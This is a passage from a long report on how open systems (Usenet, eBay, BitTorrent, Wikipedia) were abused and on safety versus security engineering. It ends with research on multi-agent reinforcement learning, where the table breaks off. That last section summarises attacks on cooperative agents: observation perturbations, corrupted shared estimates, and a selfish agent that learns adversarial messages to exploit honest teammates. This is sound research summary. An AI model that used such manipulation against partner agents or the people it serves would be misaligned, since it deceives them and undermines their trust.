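Few people ever alter the TCP software on their computers, which is probably why its voluntary rules have lasted. Users of online platforms, by contrast, can change their behaviour as soon as they would benefit. The founders of Usenet, eBay and Wikipedia at first relied on strangers to behave well, while BitTorrent's designer expected some selfishness and built in a penalty for it. All four were abused, and researchers have measured the abuse in some detail on all but Usenet, where the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

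### Usenet: customs without enforcement

Usenet is a worldwide discussion system devised in 1979 by Tom Truscott and Jim Ellis, graduate students at Duke University. Users post articles to newsgroups on particular topics, and each server copies new articles to its neighbours. There is no central owner who can delete an article or ban a user. For about fifteen years the main protection was custom. Experienced users told newcomers not to advertise or stray off the topic, and a university could close the account of a student who persisted. This worked while most newcomers arrived each autumn, at the start of the academic year. From 1993 commercial access providers brought in new users all year round, faster than experienced users could teach them the customs.

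On 12 April 1994 two immigration lawyers from Arizona, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their services for the US green card lottery in more than 5,500 newsgroups. Usenet lets an author list several newsgroups on one article, so that someone who reads them all sees it only once. The lawyers' program instead posted a separate copy to each group, so readers saw the advertisement repeatedly. Their complaints repeatedly crashed the access provider's server, and the provider closed the account. Canter and Siegel said the advertisement had brought in about $100,000 of business at almost no cost, and wrote a book advising others to do the same. Angry replies had been enough to deter people who cared what a newsgroup thought of them, but Canter and Siegel did not care.

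The first technical defence used a weakness in Usenet. The author of an article could send a cancel message, a request for every server to delete it. Servers checked only that the names on the two messages matched, and anyone could type any name. When the lawyers advertised again, a Norwegian programmer, Arnt Gulbrandsen, wrote a program that forged cancel messages for their articles. Other volunteers took up the work and agreed on a limit that ignored what a message said, so that they would not be judging opinions. For each copy of a message, they took the square root of the number of newsgroups it listed, then added up the results. One article listing nine groups scored 3, while nine separate copies listing one group each scored 9. A total of 20 within 45 days counted as spam.

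Forged cancel messages were just as useful to attackers. Somebody used them against critics of Scientology, and in September 1996 a wave of them deleted about 25,000 articles. Many administrators then told their servers to ignore cancel messages, so honest authors could no longer reliably withdraw their own articles. A method that lets authors prove an article is theirs became a proposed internet standard only in 2018.

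Other groups turned to moderation, in which a volunteer read each article before it appeared. This kept out most advertisements, but it slowed conversation and stopped it whenever the volunteer was busy. The original design of moderation also relied on honesty, because servers accepted any article with a line stating that a moderator had approved it. Many users stopped giving their real email addresses because spammers were collecting them from newsgroups, which made it harder for readers to reply privately. Usenet's discussions later moved to web forums and social networks, whose owners could ban people. Those sites were also easier to use, so spam was probably only one cause of Usenet's decline.

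### eBay: why dissatisfied buyers kept quiet

On eBay the buyer normally pays first and has to trust the seller to send what he described. From 1996 users could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and for years both buyer and seller could do so after each sale. If a dealer sent a worse washing machine than he had promised, the buyer could warn others with a negative rating. But each rating appeared immediately, and the dealer could respond with a negative rating. Because about 65% of eBay's users both bought and sold, this could reduce the buyer's own future sales.

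In *Engineering Trust* (2012), Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, who were advising eBay on its rating system, looked for signs of such retaliation in about 700,000 transactions from seven countries. Buyers and sellers each left ratings about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have left one in 49% of sales, but both did in 64%. When both ratings were bad, the seller's came second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who gave a bad rating typically did so within a day if the buyer had given one first, and after about three days if the buyer's rating had been positive.

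Retaliation occurred in less than 1.2% of the eBay sales in which both sides left ratings, partly because buyers could see past retaliation in a seller's record and many stayed silent. Counting attacks would therefore have understated the problem, since the threat also suppressed the honest reports that everyone relied on. In a US sample, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn. Another study that Bolton and colleagues cite estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21% of transactions.

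Bolton and colleagues set up a laboratory market with 192 students to test whether different rules would help. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for an item from one seller, and the winner paid automatically. The seller then chose a quality between 0 and 100%, so a dishonest seller could keep the money and send nothing. Full quality cost the seller 100 units and was worth between 100 and 300 to the buyer. Because winning buyers always paid, sellers had no legitimate reason to give them negative ratings.

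The researchers compared eBay's open system with two alternatives. In the blind system, neither side saw the other's rating before giving its own. The third kept the open ratings and added a separate score from buyers only, which sellers could not see before rating the buyer.

| System | Buyers who left ratings | Sellers who left ratings | Total gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 80% | 60% | 47% of the maximum |
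| Blind | 68% | 34% | 16% more than open |
| Open, plus buyers' score | 77% | 57% | 27% more than open |

Only the 27% improvement was statistically significant. Blind ratings were more honest, but they also removed useful reciprocity, where one side's praise prompts the other to report a good sale. The third system protected critics and kept this reciprocity. Bolton and colleagues designed it after studying how people cooperated as well as how they retaliated. A security specialist who looked only at retaliation might well have chosen the blind version.

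eBay introduced a form of the buyers' score in 2007. Among buyers who gave a seller the lowest average score, about 15% still gave a positive open rating. They were right to be careful. When a buyer combined the lowest score with open praise, the seller retaliated 0.4% of the time, compared with 46.8% when the open rating was negative too.

A year later eBay went further. Its *Upcoming Changes to Feedback* (2008) announced that from May sellers could no longer give buyers negative or neutral ratings. The company explained that buyers feared retaliation and bought less after receiving a bad rating. The new rule let dishonest buyers demand extras by threatening a bad rating. eBay therefore let sellers block buyers with a record of unpaid purchases or policy violations, and promised to act on clear evidence of extortion. Some sellers boycotted the site for a week. According to the University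 of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2014), strategic sellers who had strongly opposed the change later put more effort into their service.

The change seems to have helped honest traders, though economists disagree about how. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market transparency, adverse selection, and moral hazard*, found that buyers became more satisfied while sellers were no more likely to leave, and concluded that existing sellers had improved. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, attribute 49–77% of the improvement to poor sellers leaving or losing market share. The findings may conflict partly because the second study counts bad sellers who stayed but sold less, while the first looks only at whether sellers left. On either account, the retrofit succeeded. eBay made the change about twelve years after it introduced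 ratings, and could impose it because, unlike the administrators of Usenet, it owned the whole system.

### Why newcomers pay when identities are free

A bad rating harms only someone who keeps the same name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated what happens when people can change names freely. In their model, a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma with random partners. After each round, some players leave and the same number of newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the record of every name. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get 0, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

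If names are permanent, nearly everyone can cooperate, because players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. If names are free, a cheat can take 2 points instead of 1 and come back as a newcomer. To deter this, life as a newcomer has to be at least 1 point worse than life as an established player. Friedman and Resnick's solution is for established players to cheat a share of newcomers, who put up with it because they will be treated well later. For players who stay a long time, the right share is about half:

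- A newcomer who is cheated gets −1 instead of 1. At even odds this costs 1 point on average, which cancels the gain from cheating and starting again.
- The established player gets 2 instead of 1, and so gains half a point on average.
- Together they lose half a point for every newcomer who joins.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better than distrusting all newcomers if the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. A community could try distrusting newcomers only after somebody has cheated, but in a large population somebody will cheat by accident in almost every round, so newcomers would still be distrusted almost all the time. The average loss, which honest newcomers bear, is about 5% if a tenth of the players leave each round and 11% if a fifth do.

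Real communities put newcomers at a disadvantage. Sellers on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and new sellers might have to accept lower prices. Friedman and Resnick also retell a newspaper report about an online support group for parents of premature babies. A girl who said she was 15 had deceived its roughly 400 members for months. Afterwards some parents stopped posting. Members gave a coordinator information to prove that they had premature babies, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

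An entry fee would discourage people from changing names, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out honest people with little money. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person one permanent pseudonym per community. An intermediary can issue these pseudonyms without learning whose they are. The cryptographic method works like carbon paper in an envelope. The applicant seals a pseudonym inside and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the pseudonym. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to the owner, because an owner can start a new agent in seconds.

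eBay has recently tried to make life easier for new sellers. Value Added Resource's *eBay Introduces Automatic Positive Feedback For Sellers* describes how eBay began posting a positive rating itself when a buyer had reported no problem and left no rating within a week of the expected delivery. At first this applied only to sellers with ten ratings or fewer. According to Morton (2025), in *New eBay Seller Protections Coming Soon*, eBay planned to extend it to all US sellers that September. An honest newcomer can now build a record faster, but so can a cheat who opens a new account and makes a few small sales before a large fraud.

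### BitTorrent: a penalty for free riders, but not for strategists

Bram Cohen released BitTorrent in 2001 to distribute large files. Many users of earlier file-sharing systems downloaded without uploading anything, and users of one system, Kazaa, could fake the credits it gave for sharing. Cohen divided each file into small blocks so that people downloading the same file, called a swarm, could trade blocks with each other. Every ten seconds, a user's program checks which partners have recently sent it data fastest and divides most of its upload capacity equally among them. It also sends some data to two partners chosen at random, which helps newcomers who have nothing to trade yet.

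Cohen's threat model therefore included free riders, and many people credited this tit-for-tat scheme with BitTorrent's success. In *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* (2007), Piatek, Isdal and colleagues considered a user who uploads just enough to get served. A partner's program only compares its senders' speeds, so a user already among the fastest gains nothing by sending faster. Piatek and colleagues measured connection speeds across about 300,000 internet addresses and used them to model a typical swarm. A user who sent each partner 100 kilobytes per second could cut that rate to 15 and lose only about 1% of the chance of getting data back. Cutting it further to 10 would lose roughly another 40%.

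The researchers built a program, BitTyrant, to find that threshold for each partner. It estimates the upload speed *u* that the partner requires and the download speed *d* that the partner provides. Every ten seconds it ranks partners by *d*/*u*, highest first, and uploads to them in that order until it runs out of capacity. It lowers *u* by 10% if the partner has sent data for three rounds and raises *u* by 20% if the partner sends nothing in return. BitTyrant follows BitTorrent's protocol throughout, so other users' programs have no violation to detect.

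Piatek and colleagues ran BitTyrant beside an ordinary program in 114 real swarms, giving both the same upload limit. The median download was 1.72 times as fast with BitTyrant, and a quarter of downloads were at least twice as fast. BitTyrant helped little in swarms where few people had the complete file yet.

They then ran a test swarm in which all 350 computers used BitTyrant. When users gave the capacity they saved back to the swarm, downloads became faster, because users with fast connections found good partners sooner. In a second version, fast users stopped uploading once more uploading would no longer speed up their own downloads. Slow users' downloads then took 733 seconds on average, compared with 314 in a swarm whose fast users held nothing back. Even users who could upload 100 kilobytes per second needed 190 seconds instead of 108. Newcomers also waited longer to get started, since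 they depend on spare capacity. Yet each user did better with BitTyrant than without it, whatever program the others used.

BitTorrent's speed depended mostly on a minority of users with fast connections, who unintentionally contributed more than they needed to. Piatek and colleagues concluded that it worked well because most people used the software unmodified. They publicly released a selfish version, BitTyrant, yet BitTorrent remained popular for many years, which suggests that few people switched to it.

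BitTorrent is evidence against the design-first claim, even though its designer, Bram Cohen, had considered cheating. His rule handled users who uploaded nothing, but not those who calculated how little they could upload. Stricter reciprocity could close this gap, but most users had slow connections and benefited from receiving more than they gave, so they had little reason to adopt a fairer system.

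### Wikipedia: cheap repair instead of prevention

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and most edits appear immediately. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger launched the encyclopedia in 2001 without any check on who was writing. It survived because the software keeps every earlier version of a page. A reader who finds an insult can restore the previous text in a click or two, which is usually less work than writing the insult. Wikipedia therefore did not need to decide in advance whom to trust.

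Errors that are easy to fix can still do harm. In 2005 a false Wikipedia biography linked the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations, and it stayed online for about four months because nobody who knew better had read it. Undoing an edit also doesn't change what earlier readers already believe. For the assistant buying a washing machine, a marketplace could hold each payment for a day and reverse it if the owner objects, but the dealer would still know that the owner would have paid £400.

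As Wikipedia grew, its volunteers wrote programs to undo vandalism. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, date the first of these to 2006, when a group of vandals was inserting the name of the cartoon character Squidward into articles. A later program, ClueBot NG, undid more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, half of them within five seconds. For less obvious cases, volunteers used tools such as Huggle, which shows suspicious edits one at a time and lets the volunteer approve or reject each with a single click.

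These defences worked well against vandals. But the number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then fell. Halfaker and colleagues studied whether the defences were driving away well-meaning newcomers. They took 100 new editors from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, and volunteers judged each newcomer's first editing session without knowing its date. Newcomers were classed as good if they seemed to be trying to help, even if their edits were poor, and as having stayed if they edited again between two and six months later.

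| Good newcomers | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit undone in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Stayed | 25.6% | 11.7% |

About 80% of newcomers meant well in early 2006, and this share then held roughly steady. Suppose that 20 of every 100 newcomers are vandals and that volunteers undo the work of all 20. At the 2006 rate, they would also undo the work of about five well-meaning newcomers, and at the 2007 rate, about fifteen. So in 2007, more than 40% of the newcomers whose work they undid would have meant well.

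The way volunteers rejected edits probably mattered too. By custom, a Wikipedia editor whose change had been undone could discuss it with whoever undid it. When newcomers tried this, volunteers who had undone the edit by hand answered 56% of the time in 2010, but Huggle users answered 7% of the time. Newcomers also tried 2,250 times to start such a discussion with fully automatic programs, which do not reply. By mid-2008, three-quarters of new users received their first message through an automated tool, and it was often a warning.

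In a statistical model of 1,708 good newcomers to Wikipedia, newcomers were less likely to stay if others had undone their edits, and less likely still if the edits were rejected with an automated tool. The estimate for the tools is very imprecise and only just statistically significant. The rules also became harder to change as these defences spread. Editors accepted 12% of proposed new policies in 2005 and about 7% from 2006 onwards. Newer editors, who had the most reason to complain about the system, had their changes to existing policies rejected more often.

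### Did the defences cause the decline?

Undone edits seem to explain only part of the fall in retention. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of good newcomers who had an edit undone in their first session rose by about 12 percentage points. If all of these additional newcomers left because of it, and about a quarter of them would otherwise have stayed, as was usual in 2006, retention would have fallen by about 3 points. It fell by 14. The rest must have other causes, some of which may still be part of Wikipedia's defences, such as warnings, deleted articles or rejections after the first session. Halfaker and colleagues say only that Wikipedia's reaction to its growth caused the decline "at least in part".

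The newcomers may have changed. More vandalism cannot explain the fall in retention, because the study excludes vandals from its retention figures. But Halfaker and colleagues combined valuable newcomers with merely well-meaning ones, because the volunteers who judged the edits often disagreed about which were which. A shift from devoted enthusiasts to casual visitors would be hard to see in the combined figure.

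There was also less easy work left. By 2009 the typical article a newcomer edited was four times as long as in 2004, and edits to longer articles were more likely to be rejected. Halfaker and colleagues argue that plenty of work remained because editors had rated only 0.36% of articles as good, but bringing a long article up to that standard takes much more skill than starting a short one. They also found that later newcomers were less likely to stay even after their model accounted for rejections.

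High turnover is normal on open platforms. *Newcomers and Hazing*, a set of lecture slides, reports that 68% of Usenet newcomers never returned and that 60% of registered Wikipedia editors made no further edit after their first 24 hours. Better treatment can affect only the newcomers who might have stayed if they had been treated well.

Later research suggests that the effect is real but limited. In 2018 Nathan TeBlunthuis, Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill repeated some of the tests on hundreds of smaller wikis and found similar patterns, including that newcomers were less likely to stay if others had undone their edits. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to Wikipedia, though small wikis can also run out of easy work. Experiments with better ways to welcome newcomers give more direct evidence about causes. *Tea & Sympathy* (Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues, 2013) describes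 the Teahouse, a page where experienced editors answer newcomers' questions. A later controlled experiment found that newcomers invited to it were more likely to stay. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) tested a page that teaches newcomers how to edit and suggests easy tasks. The page produced modest gains across 27 non-English Wikipedias.

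Wikipedia is therefore good evidence against the retrofit claim, even if its defences caused only part of the decline. The tools rejected people who would have caused no trouble. Removing the tools would not have been sensible, because volunteers would have had to do far more work to keep articles accurate. But the tools' designers had measured success by how quickly vandalism disappeared, which did not account for the loss of newcomers.

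In 2015 Halfaker and others at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, released ORES, a scoring system that separately predicts whether an edit damages the article and whether the editor meant well. With both scores, a volunteer can undo a newcomer's clumsy edit and send an explanation instead of a vandalism warning.

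## Safety engineering and security engineering as separate professions

In industries such as chemicals, power, cars and aircraft, safety engineers guard against accidents and security engineers guard against attackers. The two professions have separate standards, methods and training. This is the closest precedent for dividing research on AI agents, although safety engineers usually deal with equipment failures, such as stuck valves, rather than bargaining between agents. Safety engineers have traditionally assumed good faith, in that they expect equipment to break and people to make mistakes but do not expect anyone to cause an accident deliberately.

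Brooks and Coole (2020), in *Divergence of Safety and Security*, compared what workplace safety officers and corporate security staff learn. Both groups study risk management, but for safety officers that means hazards and accidents, and for security staff it means crime. Brooks and Coole argue that merging the two professions would dilute both, and they expect the professions to diverge further. Their evidence comes from courses and professional frameworks, so it shows that the occupations differ but not whether separating them makes people safer.

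In industrial control engineering, the division once had a good physical basis, because safety systems were isolated from other networks. Control Global's *Safety and security* reports that safety design and control-system security followed parallel paths until recently, and attributes the new interest in joining them to the fact that safety systems now connect to those networks.

The division has had a practical benefit in nuclear diplomacy. Qi and colleagues note that the United States often found it easier to share safety technology with other countries than security technology, which could reveal weaknesses in its own systems. They also describe a drawback in the regulation of medical devices. US rules already required manufacturers to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed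 a law on it in 2022.

### How each profession measures risk

The main safety standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, covers electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as a controller that closes a valve when tank pressure gets too high. Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function needed only occasionally, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed. IEC 62443, the security standard for industrial control systems, also has levels 1 to 4, plus a 0 for no protection, but it defines them by the kind of attacker they protect against. The figures below are from Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ*, and the descriptions of attackers are from PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* and ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles*.

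| Level | IEC 61508: chance of failing when needed | IEC 62443: what the system should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Casual or accidental violations |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Attackers with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and knowledge of industrial systems |
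| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | The same, but with extensive resources and high motivation |

To see how the safety calculation works, suppose that a valve sticks once in a hundred years on average and that engineers test it every year. A stuck valve goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the chance that it is stuck when needed is about 0.01 × ½ = 0.005, which is within SIL 2. Testing it more often would lower the figure, because the calculation "takes credit for proof testing" (The 61508 Association, *10B SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6*, 2024).

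The engineers then add a second valve, so that an accident requires both to stick. If the valves fail independently, the chance of this is about 0.01²/3, or 1 in 30,000. But corrosion or a bad batch can affect both valves. If one failure in twenty affects both, the chance rises to about 0.00028, or 1 in 3,600, which is still good enough for SIL 3.

An attacker who has learned how to hold one valve open can probably do the same to the other. The share of failures that affect both valves then rises from one in twenty to all of them, and he can choose a moment when the pressure is high. The second valve still prevents accidents, but the figure of 0.00028 doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed, because it depends on failures being mostly independent and unrelated to when the pressure is high.

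One response, proposed by Barry Ezell and colleagues, is to measure terrorism risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the harm it would do. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how this method can go wrong even when every estimate is accurate.

In their example, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. Under a standard analysis, the defender expects plan B and spends the whole budget protecting against it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, he chooses B with a probability of 60% and otherwise tries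 A.

- Protecting heavily against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average.
- Protecting lightly against both saves (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 800,000 = 576,000.

The defender failed to account for what the attacker could learn. Brown and Cox agree that the standard answer is right if the attacker's research cannot change his choice. They also point out that publishing a ranking of likely attacks can make it wrong, because an attacker who knows the ranking may avoid the attacks at the top.

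Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) reach a similar conclusion about budgets in *Nature plays with dice*. In their model, the best defence against chance concentrates money on the sites where it has the most effect, while the best defence against an opponent spreads money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. A team that allocates its budget using accident statistics can therefore protect the wrong sites against an attacker, even if its calculations are correct.

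In *Improving Homeland Security Decisions*, Ezell and colleagues acknowledge the limitations of probabilistic analysis but defend it as one method among several. This is reasonable, because anyone with a limited budget has to treat some attacks as more likely than others, and Brown and Cox use probabilities themselves. The dispute is mainly about treating the attacker's choice as a fixed number. Security levels avoid that mistake but are hard to use in a budget, since a plant's owner can't work out from "moderate motivation" how many lives another million pounds would save.

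### The Jeep and Triton attacks

In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee through the mobile phone network while a journalist, who had agreed to the test, drove it on a highway near St Louis. They got in through the entertainment system and could send commands from there to other parts of the car. They disabled the accelerator on the highway and later disabled the brakes at low speed in a car park.

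The parts of the car exchanged messages over a CAN bus, a shared connection introduced by the German company Bosch in 1986. A CAN message has a label for its contents and a checksum, but nothing that proves who sent it. The checksum is very good at catching errors caused by electrical noise, but like Alice's checksum in the example from Lin and colleagues, it doesn't stop a deliberate forger. Trusting every component was reasonable when cars had no outside connections. The entertainment system introduced one, but the brakes still accepted any message that arrived on the bus.

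Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles for a software update. The phone company Sprint also blocked the researchers' route through its network, which protected the cars at once without changing them. This outside safeguard worked well against this attack, but the cars' components still accepted each other's messages without verifying the sender. Adding that check is harder because an ordinary CAN message holds only eight bytes of data, so a message authentication code leaves less room for data, and the components need secret keys.

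The Triton malware, which investigators found in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, targeted the plant's safety system, whose Triconex controllers were designed to shut down equipment when conditions became dangerous. Each controller had three processors that ran the same program and voted, so that one could fail without harm. The attackers reached a computer that engineers used to program the controllers and tried to install their own code. This design protects well against independent faults, but an attacker who can change the program can change it on all three processors.

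Safety engineering did help. The controllers detected an inconsistency between their processors and shut the plant down safely, apparently because the attackers had made a mistake. After the first shutdown, in June, the plant's staff and the supplier looked for an equipment fault. Investigators found the malware only after a second shutdown, in August.

Triton is a good argument for having safety and security engineers work together, but not for connecting their equipment. A safety controller that nobody can reprogram from another network would have been much harder to attack. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but someone had left it in the wrong position. A security engineer would recognize this as a way in for attackers, but a safety engineer might think it merely untidy.

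### When safety and security requirements conflict

Safety and security engineers sometimes need opposite things from the same component. In 1911 a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 people, some of whom died because managers kept an exit locked, reportedly to prevent theft. Modern electric locks raise the same problem when the power fails. A lock that opens lets people escape a fire, but it also lets an intruder get in by cutting the power. A lock that stays shut keeps the intruder out but may trap people inside.

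A common solution is a bar that opens the door from the inside while it stays locked from the outside. This works when the people escaping and the people breaking in are on different sides of the door. In a shop, the thief is also inside, so some shops use exits that sound an alarm and open after 15 seconds, or immediately if the fire alarm goes off. A thief could still set off the fire alarm, so this is a compromise, but a fire officer thinking only about escape or a security guard thinking only about theft would not have arrived at it.

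After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines strengthened cockpit doors to keep terrorists out. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Schulman (2020), in *Safety and Security: Managerial Tensions and Synergies*, observes that protecting the cockpit from outsiders had created an opportunity for an insider. Needham and Schroeder had also overlooked the dishonest insider, but their protocol could be repaired with almost no drawbacks. The cockpit door is harder to fix, because if the captain could always open it, a hijacker could force the captain to do so.

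Schulman also describes a conflict between how organisations manage safety and how they manage security. Nuclear plants and air traffic control centres stay safe partly because staff share information widely and report small warning signs early. Security requires limits on who knows what, and attackers hide or fake the warning signs. The washing-machine assistant faces the same conflict over its owner's £400 limit. Schulman heard the chief executive of a large utility claim that good safety management should also take care of security, and thought this "a convenient untruth".

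### Attempts to rejoin the professions

The standards bodies have mostly kept the professions separate and defined where they should work together. According to BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the draft third edition of the safety standard requires engineers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards. It leaves detailed security requirements to IEC 62443 and refers readers to a technical report on coordinating the two. The new edition should appear in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

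*Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) proposes that safety and security specialists work independently but exchange results at agreed points. The paper rejects complete separation, but it also criticises earlier joint methods, most of which extended safety techniques and discarded much of the security information. As with Parnas's modules, each group can use its own methods, provided that somebody has chosen the right information to exchange.

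Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a method called STPA. It starts with the losses that nobody will accept, then maps who or what controls the system. For each command, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, continue it for too long, or stop it too soon. They then look for causes. In *Systems thinking for safety and security* (2013), Leveson and her colleague William Young presented a security version, STPA-Sec, which adds deliberate causes to that search.

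For the washing-machine assistant, one unacceptable loss is paying for a machine that never arrives, so analysts examine the payment command. Paying too early is dangerous whether the assistant misread the delivery date or the dealer lied about it. A rule that releases the money only on delivery covers both cases, and analysts can find it without knowing how many dealers are dishonest. The method probably helps less with gradual leaks of information, such as a dealer working out the £400 limit from a series of replies.

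There is little evidence that joint analysis finds more hazards than two separate analyses. STPA's developers report that it found the same accident scenarios as older safety methods, plus many in which no component had failed. But they were comparing safety methods with each other, and they have an interest in the result. Finding more scenarios also doesn't prove that a plant is safer.

A fair test would give many teams the same design and the same number of working hours. Half the teams would mix safety and security engineers, and the other half would be split into separate safety and security groups that exchange reports at the end. The organisers would plant flaws in the design, including some that cause harm only when an attack coincides with an accident, and count how many each team found and how many false alarms it raised.

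### What historical cases can establish

The Jeep and Triton cases are famous because something went wrong. Suppose engineers build 1,000 systems, 800 with separate safety and security teams and 200 with joint teams, and 5% of each kind fail. Separation made no difference, but a historian who studies only the 50 failures will find that 40 of them, or 80%, came from separate teams, which makes separation look like the cause. To compare the failure rates, the historian would also need to know about the 950 systems that worked, and hardly anyone writes about those.

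Other distortions push in different directions. Attackers prefer popular systems, so if trusting designs spread faster, as email did, they will also suffer more famous attacks. People tend to forget designs that were too strict to attract users, along with the cooperation those designs prevented. When a protection deters an attacker completely, there may be no incident to record.

The historical cases also have no control group, since nobody can rerun the 1980s with authenticated email or Wikipedia's growth without its anti-vandalism tools. A single case can refute a general claim. It can also reveal a mechanism, as when engineers trace how a command got from the Jeep's entertainment system to its brakes. But it can't show how often separation fails or whether a joint team would have done better.

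Researchers could correct for some of this by starting from a list of designs instead of a list of disasters. They might take every communication protocol that one standards body published in a given decade. People who did not know how each protocol turned out would read the original documents and record whether the designers had a threat model. Others would follow all the protocols for the same number of years, counting attacks, losses to honest users and failures to attract users. They would compare the protocols that had a threat model with those that did not, both overall and among protocols with similar numbers of users, to account for popularity.

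Researchers could also study protections that spread gradually, such as route-origin validation, which networks adopted at different times, by comparing how harm changed at early and late adopters. Early adopters may be better run in other ways, so the comparison should include several years before adoption. Researchers would also have to check how each incident was classified, since an attack like the one behind Triton's first shutdown may be recorded as an equipment fault.

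## Experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning to cooperate

Researchers who train software agents can run the same team with and without an attacker and compare the scores. Most of these experiments use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn together.

### How a team learns to rely on its members

In Overcooked, a cooking game that researchers often use, two cooks share a kitchen and get the same reward whenever they serve a soup. They start by moving at random. The training algorithm makes actions that led to a high team score more likely, and over thousands of rounds the cooks settle into a routine. Many methods give the algorithm information about the whole game during training, although each agent must later act on its own partial view.

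Because the reward depends on both cooks, each learns what works with the partner it has. If that partner always walks clockwise around the kitchen, the cook learns to walk clockwise too. It never meets anyone coming the other way, so it doesn't learn how to respond. The designers have then built in an unstated assumption that partners will act in good faith.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, measured how fragile such a routine can be. One cook had learned by playing with a copy of itself, and the pair scored 240. The researchers then searched for a partner that this cook would play badly with, and found one that walked anticlockwise. The two scored 4.6, because each acted as if the other would get out of the way. The new partner's habit would have worked well with a cook who shared it, so it was not sabotaging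 the game.

An attacker can also disrupt a team's cooperation without joining the team. In a combat game based on StarCraft, teammates do best if they all shoot at the weakest enemy, so they need to agree on which one that is. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) describes attacks that make small changes to what each agent sees so that teammates will disagree. The researchers tested these attacks on 22 tasks and found that they can work without access to the agents' networks, actions or rewards.

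### Early attacks on cooperative agents

Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, argued that the techniques that help agents cooperate can create new weaknesses. They considered three:

- Agents may keep a shared estimate of what each of them privately knows. An attacker can corrupt this estimate even if the observations behind it are safe.
- In a large group, each agent may respond to the average of all the others. Random errors mostly cancel out in an average, but small changes that an attacker coordinates do not.
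- Agents may cooperate only while others seem to be cooperating. An attacker can make honest partners look like cheats.

Fujimoto and Pedersen tested interference only with the shared estimates. In their experiment, two players each receive one of 12 items and send one of 12 signals. Each then privately requests one of 144 possible trades, and both score 1 if they both request the right one. Without interference, nearly all teams learned to play perfectly within about 1,000 training episodes. The researchers then altered the estimates during training, using full access to the agents' network to find the most harmful changes. Those teams did not converge on the best play, even under the weakest of three attacks.

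This is limited evidence of a practical danger. The values in the estimates range from 0 to 1, and even the weakest attack could change each of them by 0.3. Few attackers could get inside a network while it is learning. The draft is also labeled preliminary and covers only five runs per condition. The general argument is stronger. A shared estimate is one more thing to protect, and security engineers who don't know that the agents rely on it will leave it unprotected.

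Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a case closer to the washing-machine dealer, an agent that merely pursues its own reward. In their main task, six agents explore a grid, and an agent earns a reward for each cell it is the first to visit. Nearby agents exchange messages, which are strings of numbers that they learn to use in training. The researchers first trained a fully cooperative team. They then replaced one member with an agent trained only to increase its own reward, while the others stayed unchanged.

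They repeated this with six agents exploring one side of a divided grid, and with 16 agents that each had to reach a goal without blocking the others. The table gives average scores per agent. Where it gives two numbers, the first is for the cooperative agents and the second for the selfish one.

| Task | All honest | All honest, no messages | Selfish agent sends messages | Selfish agent cannot send | After the team retrains |
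|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | 67.1 | 63.2 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
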